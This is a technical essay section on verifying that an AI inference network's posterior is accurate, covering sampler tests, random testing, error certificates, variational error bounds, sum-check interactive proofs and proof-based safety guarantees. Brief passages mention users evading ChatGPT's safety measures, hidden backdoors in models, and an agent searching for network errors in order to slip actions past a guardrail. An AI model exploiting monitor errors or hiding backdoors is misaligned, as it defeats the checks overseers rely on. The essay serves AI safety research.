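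### Comparing draws with a known posterior

Suppose an outside party knows the exact posterior but can only draw samples from the network. If there are N possible hypotheses, they need on the order of √N/ε² draws in the worst case to distinguish a perfect network from one at total variation distance ε from the posterior. With 100 yes-or-no unknowns, N is 2¹⁰⁰, and detecting a distance of 0.1 takes about 10¹⁷ draws, or more than 3,000 years at a million draws per second.

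The square root arises because the tester has to wait for a repeated draw. Suppose the posterior is uniform over all N hypotheses, but a faulty network draws only from a randomly chosen half of them. The total variation distance is 0.5, yet each draw looks like a reasonable hypothesis. A tester who does not know which half is missing learns something only when a hypothesis comes up twice, which happens more often with the faulty network than with a correct one. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, neither network is likely to repeat a hypothesis in much fewer than 10¹⁵ draws.

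The posterior is often much easier to test than this. If the posterior gives theory 3 a probability of 0.2, a network that never draws theory 3 would be easy to detect within 50 draws. But the test gets harder if the tester has only draws from the posterior, not its probabilities. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) cites a lower bound on the number of draws that grows as 2^(2n/3) for n yes-or-no unknowns, which is about 10²⁰ draws when n is 100.

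Conditional sampling avoids most of this work. The tester names two hypotheses and has the sampler choose between them repeatedly. In the three-theory example, an exact sampler would choose theory 1 over theory 3 half the time. A network that gives theory 3 a weight of 0.001 would choose theory 1 more than 99% of the time, so 20 choices would almost certainly reveal the error.

Pote and Meel's test, Barbarik3, repeatedly takes one hypothesis from the correct distribution and one from the sampler, and checks how the sampler chooses between them. With high probability, it accepts a sampler if every probability is within a small factor of the correct one, and rejects it if the total variation distance exceeds a chosen limit. It may accept or reject samplers that fall in between. For 100 unknowns and a limit of 0.1, the formula for the number of queries gives a few hundred thousand, ignoring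 constants and logarithmic factors. Its predecessor, Barbarik2, could need exponentially many. In experiments on two samplers, Barbarik3 needed at least 10 times fewer samples for one and 450 times fewer for the other.

Barbarik3 is of limited use on inference networks because it requires draws from the correct distribution and the probability of any hypothesis under it, which means already having the exact posterior. The sampler must also behave the same way when restricted to two options as it does normally. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020), which introduced Barbarik2, notes that the original Barbarik's guarantee of rejecting a bad sampler depends on this kind of consistency. A language-based network might choose correctly when asked to compare theories 1 and 3 but leave theory 3 out of its ordinary answers, and it would still pass the test.

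### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Random testing is simpler and requires only query access to the network. If a network passes all of 10,000 independent tests, its failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a network with a failure rate of 0.03% or higher has at most about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

This limit applies only to queries drawn in the same way as the test queries. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, 10,000 random tests contain about ten dangerous actions. If the network catches all ten, this shows with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 26% of dangerous actions. Testing 10,000 dangerous actions without a miss would lower that limit to 0.03%, but only for the kinds of danger the testers included.

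Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same reasoning in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but the confidence in that figure is only 63%. The 95% limit is about three per million miles. They add that other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, which would make the test out of date. Test results can also stop holding when people deliberately look for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

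The tester also has to know the correct answers. For a probability of harm, the correct answer is the posterior predictive, which a single outcome doesn't reveal. A harmless outcome is likely whether the correct probability was 0.775% or 4.62%. Calibration tests address this by using many outcomes, but they measure only an average across them.

### How one overlooked theory can prove an error

An outsider who can calculate the prior times the likelihood can prove that the network without theory 3 is wrong. The products for theories 1 and 2 add up to 0.040, and the network gives these two theories a total probability of 1. Suppose the outsider thinks of theory 3 and calculates its product, 0.010. The posterior probability of theories 1 and 2 together is then at most

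0.040 / (0.040 + 0.010) = 0.8

Any further theories would lower this figure, so the total variation distance is at least 0.2 even if the outsider has missed some. Anyone can verify this by calculating three products. Theory 3 is therefore a certificate of the error, meaning evidence that lets someone verify a claim with feasible effort, without trusting whoever produced the evidence.

Showing that no important theory is missing is much harder. The outsider has to put an upper bound on the sum of prior times likelihood over all unlisted theories. When the data are discrete, a likelihood can't exceed 1, so this sum is at most the total prior probability of the unlisted theories. If the outsider has listed only theories 1 and 2, the remaining prior is 0.2, and the unlisted theories could hold up to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or 83%, of the posterior. To prove that they hold less than 1%, the outsider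 would have to list theories until the remaining prior was below about 0.0004.

This method fails with realistic data. If the best theory gives a long series of observations a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as the correct theory would for a thousand fair coin tosses, the prior left for unlisted theories would have to be even smaller. No list of feasible length could achieve that when the prior is spread over a vast number of theories. A tighter limit on the likelihood of unlisted theories would help, but someone would have to prove that it applied to theories nobody has examined.

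The two tasks differ much as proving a formula satisfiable differs from proving it unsatisfiable. A single satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but complexity theorists expect that many unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability.

### Measuring error on simulated data

In a simulation, the tester knows which hypothesis produced the data. Domke (2021), in *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference*, uses this to estimate a network's average divergence from the exact posterior without computing the evidence. The tester draws a hypothesis θ from the prior, simulates data x from it, and draws another hypothesis θ′ from the network's output for x. The tester then calculates

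d = ln( p(θ, x) / q(θ | x) ) − ln( p(θ′, x) / q(θ′ | x) )

Replacing each joint probability p(θ, x) with the posterior probability would subtract ln p(x) from both terms, so the unknown evidence cancels. The average of d over many simulations is therefore the average over data sets of KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q).

For the Gaussian encoder with slope 0.4, this average is 0.04 nats, and 1,000 simulations would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.009. That is enough to detect the error, whereas a coverage test would need about 9,000 simulations. Like calibration tests, the method can also detect omitted theories. Theory 3 occurs together with the observations in the running example in 1% of simulations, and in each of these d is infinite for the network that dropped theory 3.

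This is an upper bound on average error, up to sampling noise. An outside party can compute it using the prior times the likelihood and the network's output probabilities, but errors on rare inputs barely affect it.

Bidirectional Monte Carlo gives information about individual simulated data sets. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, obtain both a lower and an upper limit on the log evidence. A simplified version with the three theories shows why this works:

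- If the tester draws theories from the prior, the average likelihood is the evidence, 0.05. The average log likelihood is −3.25, which is below ln 0.05, or −3.00, because averaging logarithms never gives more than the logarithm of the average.
- If the tester draws theories from the exact posterior, the average of one divided by the likelihood is 20, or one divided by the evidence. The same inequality now works in the other direction, and the average log likelihood is −2.76, which is above −3.00.

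The network that dropped theory 3 has an ELBO of −3.22. Its KL(q ‖ p) is the log evidence minus the ELBO. Since the log evidence is at most −2.76, the divergence is at most 0.46 nats. The actual divergence is 0.223 nats.

In larger problems the prior and posterior differ so much that these simple limits would be very far apart. Grosse and colleagues therefore move between the prior and posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, starting from a prior draw for the lower limit and from a posterior draw for the upper one. The two limits converge on the true value as the number of steps grows.

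The backward run needs an exact posterior draw, which is available only for simulated data. Grosse and colleagues say they know of no way to get accurate upper limits on real data. They suggest running the method on simulated data that resemble the real data, which gives a rough indication of accuracy but no guarantee. They also warn against relying on agreement between estimators, because very different algorithms have produced nearly identical, high-confidence estimates that were all far from the true value.

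*Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) describes two ways to use such methods to check an inference algorithm. The first, BREAD, uses reverse annealing to bound the algorithm's symmetric divergence from the posterior. The second, from *AIDE* (2017), compares the algorithm with a trusted reference and produces an estimate that is, on average, at least as large as the symmetric divergence between them. AIDE can use real data, but it shows only that the algorithm is close to the reference. *Quantifying the probable approximation error of probabilistic inference programs* (2016) calls a similar bound "subjective" because it depends on beliefs about the reference's accuracy. An outsider who doubts the network would need a reason to trust the reference.

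### Error bounds for one real data set

In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) derive error bounds that apply to the observed data. They first show that a small KL divergence does not guarantee accurate variances or means. When KL(q ‖ p) is below 0.12 nats, the variance of the posterior p can still be any number of times larger than that of the approximation q. When it is below 0.9 nats, the means can be any number of posterior standard deviations apart.

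They therefore bound the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the version they call W₂ is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε, and so do the standard deviations of each unknown. Their bound combines the ELBO with an upper limit on the log evidence called the CUBO:

CUBO = ½ ln E[w²], with w = p(θ, x) / q(θ)

W₂ ≤ C × [ exp( 2(CUBO − ELBO) ) − 1 ]^(1/4)

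Here E is an average over draws from the approximation q, and C grows with the spread of q. The evidence does not have to be known, but q must give positive probability wherever the posterior does, and its tails must be heavy enough for the average of w² to be finite and light enough for C to be finite.

Huggins and colleagues tested the bound on a model of treatment effects in eight schools and on a small regression, using long MCMC runs or the exact posterior to find the actual errors. The last column gives the largest posterior standard deviation in any direction, as a guide to scale:

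| Approximation | Bound on W₂ | Error in means | Error in standard deviations | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, original parameters | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| Schools, transformed parameters | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| Regression, no correlations | 8.4 | Below 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Regression, with correlations | 0.39 | 0.01 | Below 0.01 | 0.93 |

The bounds rank the approximations sensibly. The bound in the third row is not low, even though the means are accurate, because the approximation misses a strong correlation. That approximation still had a good score of 0.34 on the Pareto diagnostic for importance weights. But the bounds are very loose. In the second row, the bound is about 100 times the error in the means. If predicted harm changed by up to one percentage point for each unit of the parameters, a bound of 15 would allow an error of 15 percentage points, which is too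 large for enforcing a 1% threshold. The bound in the last row would allow an error of 0.39 points.

A more serious weakness, which importance weights share, is that the user estimates the CUBO from the approximation's own draws. Suppose again that a network gives theory 3 a weight of 0.001. The true CUBO is −1.14, well above the log evidence of −3.00, so the theorem's error bound is correctly large. But if theory 3 never appears among the draws, the estimates of the CUBO and the ELBO are both −3.22, and the estimated bound is zero. Huggins and colleagues note that standard inequalities can turn such estimates into limits that hold with high probability. Those inequalities require some prior limit on how large the weights can be, which an outsider worried about a missing theory doesn't have.

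### Verifying an exact answer without computing it

An interactive proof avoids this problem by letting the outsider (the verifier) test a claim by asking random questions of a powerful but untrusted prover that has done the full calculation. The verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover and rejects a false claim with high probability, however much computing power the prover has.

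The sum-check protocol, a standard method from complexity theory, can verify a sum with exponentially many terms. To apply it to the three theories, label each with two bits, a and b, and write the products of prior and likelihood in thousandths: 10 for theory 1 (00), 30 for theory 2 (01), 10 for theory 3 (10) and 0 for the unused label 11. The polynomial

g(a, b) = 10 + 20b − 30ab

takes these four values when a and b are 0 or 1. The prover claims that they add up to 50, which is the evidence of 0.050.

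1. The prover adds up over b and sends the result as a function of a, which is 40 − 30a. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, 40 and 10, add up to 50.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 7. The function gives −170, so the prover must now show that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to −170.
3. The prover sends g(7, b), which is 10 − 190b. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, 10 and −180, add up to −170.
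4. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 5, for which the prover's function gives −940. The verifier then calculates g(7, 5) directly from the formula and gets −940 as well.

Suppose the prover leaves out theory 3 and claims a total of 40. To pass the first check, it must send a function other than the correct one, such as 40 − 40a. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so for a random a the prover almost always has another false total to justify. At a = 7, it must justify −240 when the correct value is −170. By the last step, the false claim is about a single value that the verifier can calculate. Practical versions do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, and the chance of accepting a false claim is at most the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by that prime.

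The verifier could check a harm estimate with two such sums, one for the evidence and one in which each product is multiplied by that theory's probability of harm. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the posterior predictive, 4.62%. The check proves that no theory in the model is missing, which a list of theories could not do. An outsider can therefore sometimes bound a network's remaining error.

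The obstacle is the amount of computation the prover must do. With 100 yes-or-no unknowns, the verifier needs only about 100 rounds, but the prover generally has to add up about 10³⁰ terms. A trained network can't compute this sum, which is the one people use inference networks to avoid. If a model's structure makes the sum easy, the proof saves the outsider some work, but the developer could have computed the exact posterior without a network. The protocol also requires discrete unknowns and a prior and likelihood expressible as a polynomial of modest degree, and nobody has such a formula for the Predictor's natural-language theories.

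### Models trained to prove their answers

A model could learn to act as the prover on the questions it can handle. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The work appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. The two guarantees in that title are the model's success rate, which is averaged over some distribution of questions, and the verifier's protection against wrong answers, which applies to every question and every possible model.

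This distinction matters for a guardrail because an agent can search for actions on which the network is wrong. If the verifier accepts each false claim with probability at most 0.1%, an agent with 1,000 false claims has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. Requiring three independent proofs of each claim lowers the limit per claim to one in a billion, and the agent's chance to at most about one in a million. The guardrail could then refuse any action without an accepted proof, so that the agent could not exploit the network's errors in this way, but it might also refuse most safe actions.

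Amit and colleagues propose training the model either on transcripts of successful proofs or by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts. They tested the approach on a simple arithmetic task. Someone still has to design a verifier for each type of question and prove that it rarely accepts wrong answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well, but a learned verifier doesn't automatically come with such a proof. For posterior probabilities, the sum-check protocol could provide the verifier, but a model can't learn to produce proofs that would take it exponential work.

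Another line of research verifies the result of learning as a whole instead of each answer. In PAC verification, which Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced, an untrusted learner helps a verifier obtain a rule whose error rate is close to the lowest possible within some class of rules. The verifier uses far fewer examples than it would need to learn alone, or a weaker kind of access to the data. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives protocols for several classes of yes-or-no functions, including functions that depend on only k of their n inputs. For that class, the verifier needs on the order of 2ᵏ random examples regardless of n, or about a thousand when k is 10.

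They also show that if the honest prover has unlimited computing power, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no functions. As with the sum-check protocol, the difficulty is the prover's work. Their efficient protocols cover much simpler functions than large neural networks and assume that all inputs are equally likely. *Neural Interactive Proofs* notes that Mutreja and Shafer have extended the idea to more general statistical algorithms. Even a version for inference networks would limit only the average error, so it would provide little information about a single unusual action.

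### Proofs that training ran as stated

An outsider can also use cryptographic proofs to check whether a developer trained a network as it says it did. The developer commits to a data set, a training program and random starting weights, and proves that running the program for a stated number of steps produces the published weights. The outsider can check the proof without repeating the training.

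Such a proof would not show that the network is accurate. In the Gaussian example, it could establish that training started at slope 0 and stopped at 0.4, but not that the correct slope is 1/2. A proof of training is evidence of accuracy only when combined with a theorem that bounds the error after that many steps. The existing theorems for GFlowNets contain constants that nobody can calculate for a typical large network.

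The proof would still help someone assess Scientist AI, because part of its safety argument concerns how it is trained. The proof could show that the stated program contains no reward based on the consequences of the Predictor's answers, and that nobody altered the weights afterwards. But a developer could run the program 100 times, watch what happens when each Predictor is released, and publish a valid proof for the one whose effects it preferred. The design forbids such selection, but a proof about a single run could not detect it.

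### What a proof certificate would add

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI systems should provide quantitative safety guarantees that others can audit. In their framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification, in the strongest cases with a formal proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that powerful AI could find such proofs even if people can't, and that a program of a few hundred lines is enough to check them. An outsider would have to trust the checking program and understand the specification, but would not need to know how the AI works.

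A proof of this kind covers every case within its scope, which random testing cannot do. But it holds only relative to the world model, so if that model comes from a trained inference network, the proof's premises include the network's error. For example, if the specification requires a probability of harm below 1% and the world model is missing theory 3, a valid proof could establish that the action meets the requirement even though the probability of harm is 4.62% under the exact posterior.

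Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for this dependence in a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of safety over n steps implies safety in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε. For world models learned with GFlowNets, Dalrymple and colleagues expect a larger network or longer training to bring convergence to the posterior, and they suggest estimating the remaining error by sampling. Like importance weights, that estimate can be misleading if the samples never reach an important theory. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they are still hard to build.

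*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour once the behaviours are complex enough, and recommends attaching a separate proof to each output. A sound verifier would again refuse some safe actions because it can't certify them, but the theorem does not imply that it would approve unsafe ones.

The framework's definition of a guarantee includes asymptotic ones, but Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Level 6 covers methods that would test every possible input if they ran forever. Level 8, which they consider the minimum for a strong guarantee, adds a formula for how much remains unchecked after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound limit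 on the probability of failure. The convergence argument for Scientist AI has no formula of the kind Level 8 requires, so on its own it would not reach that level.
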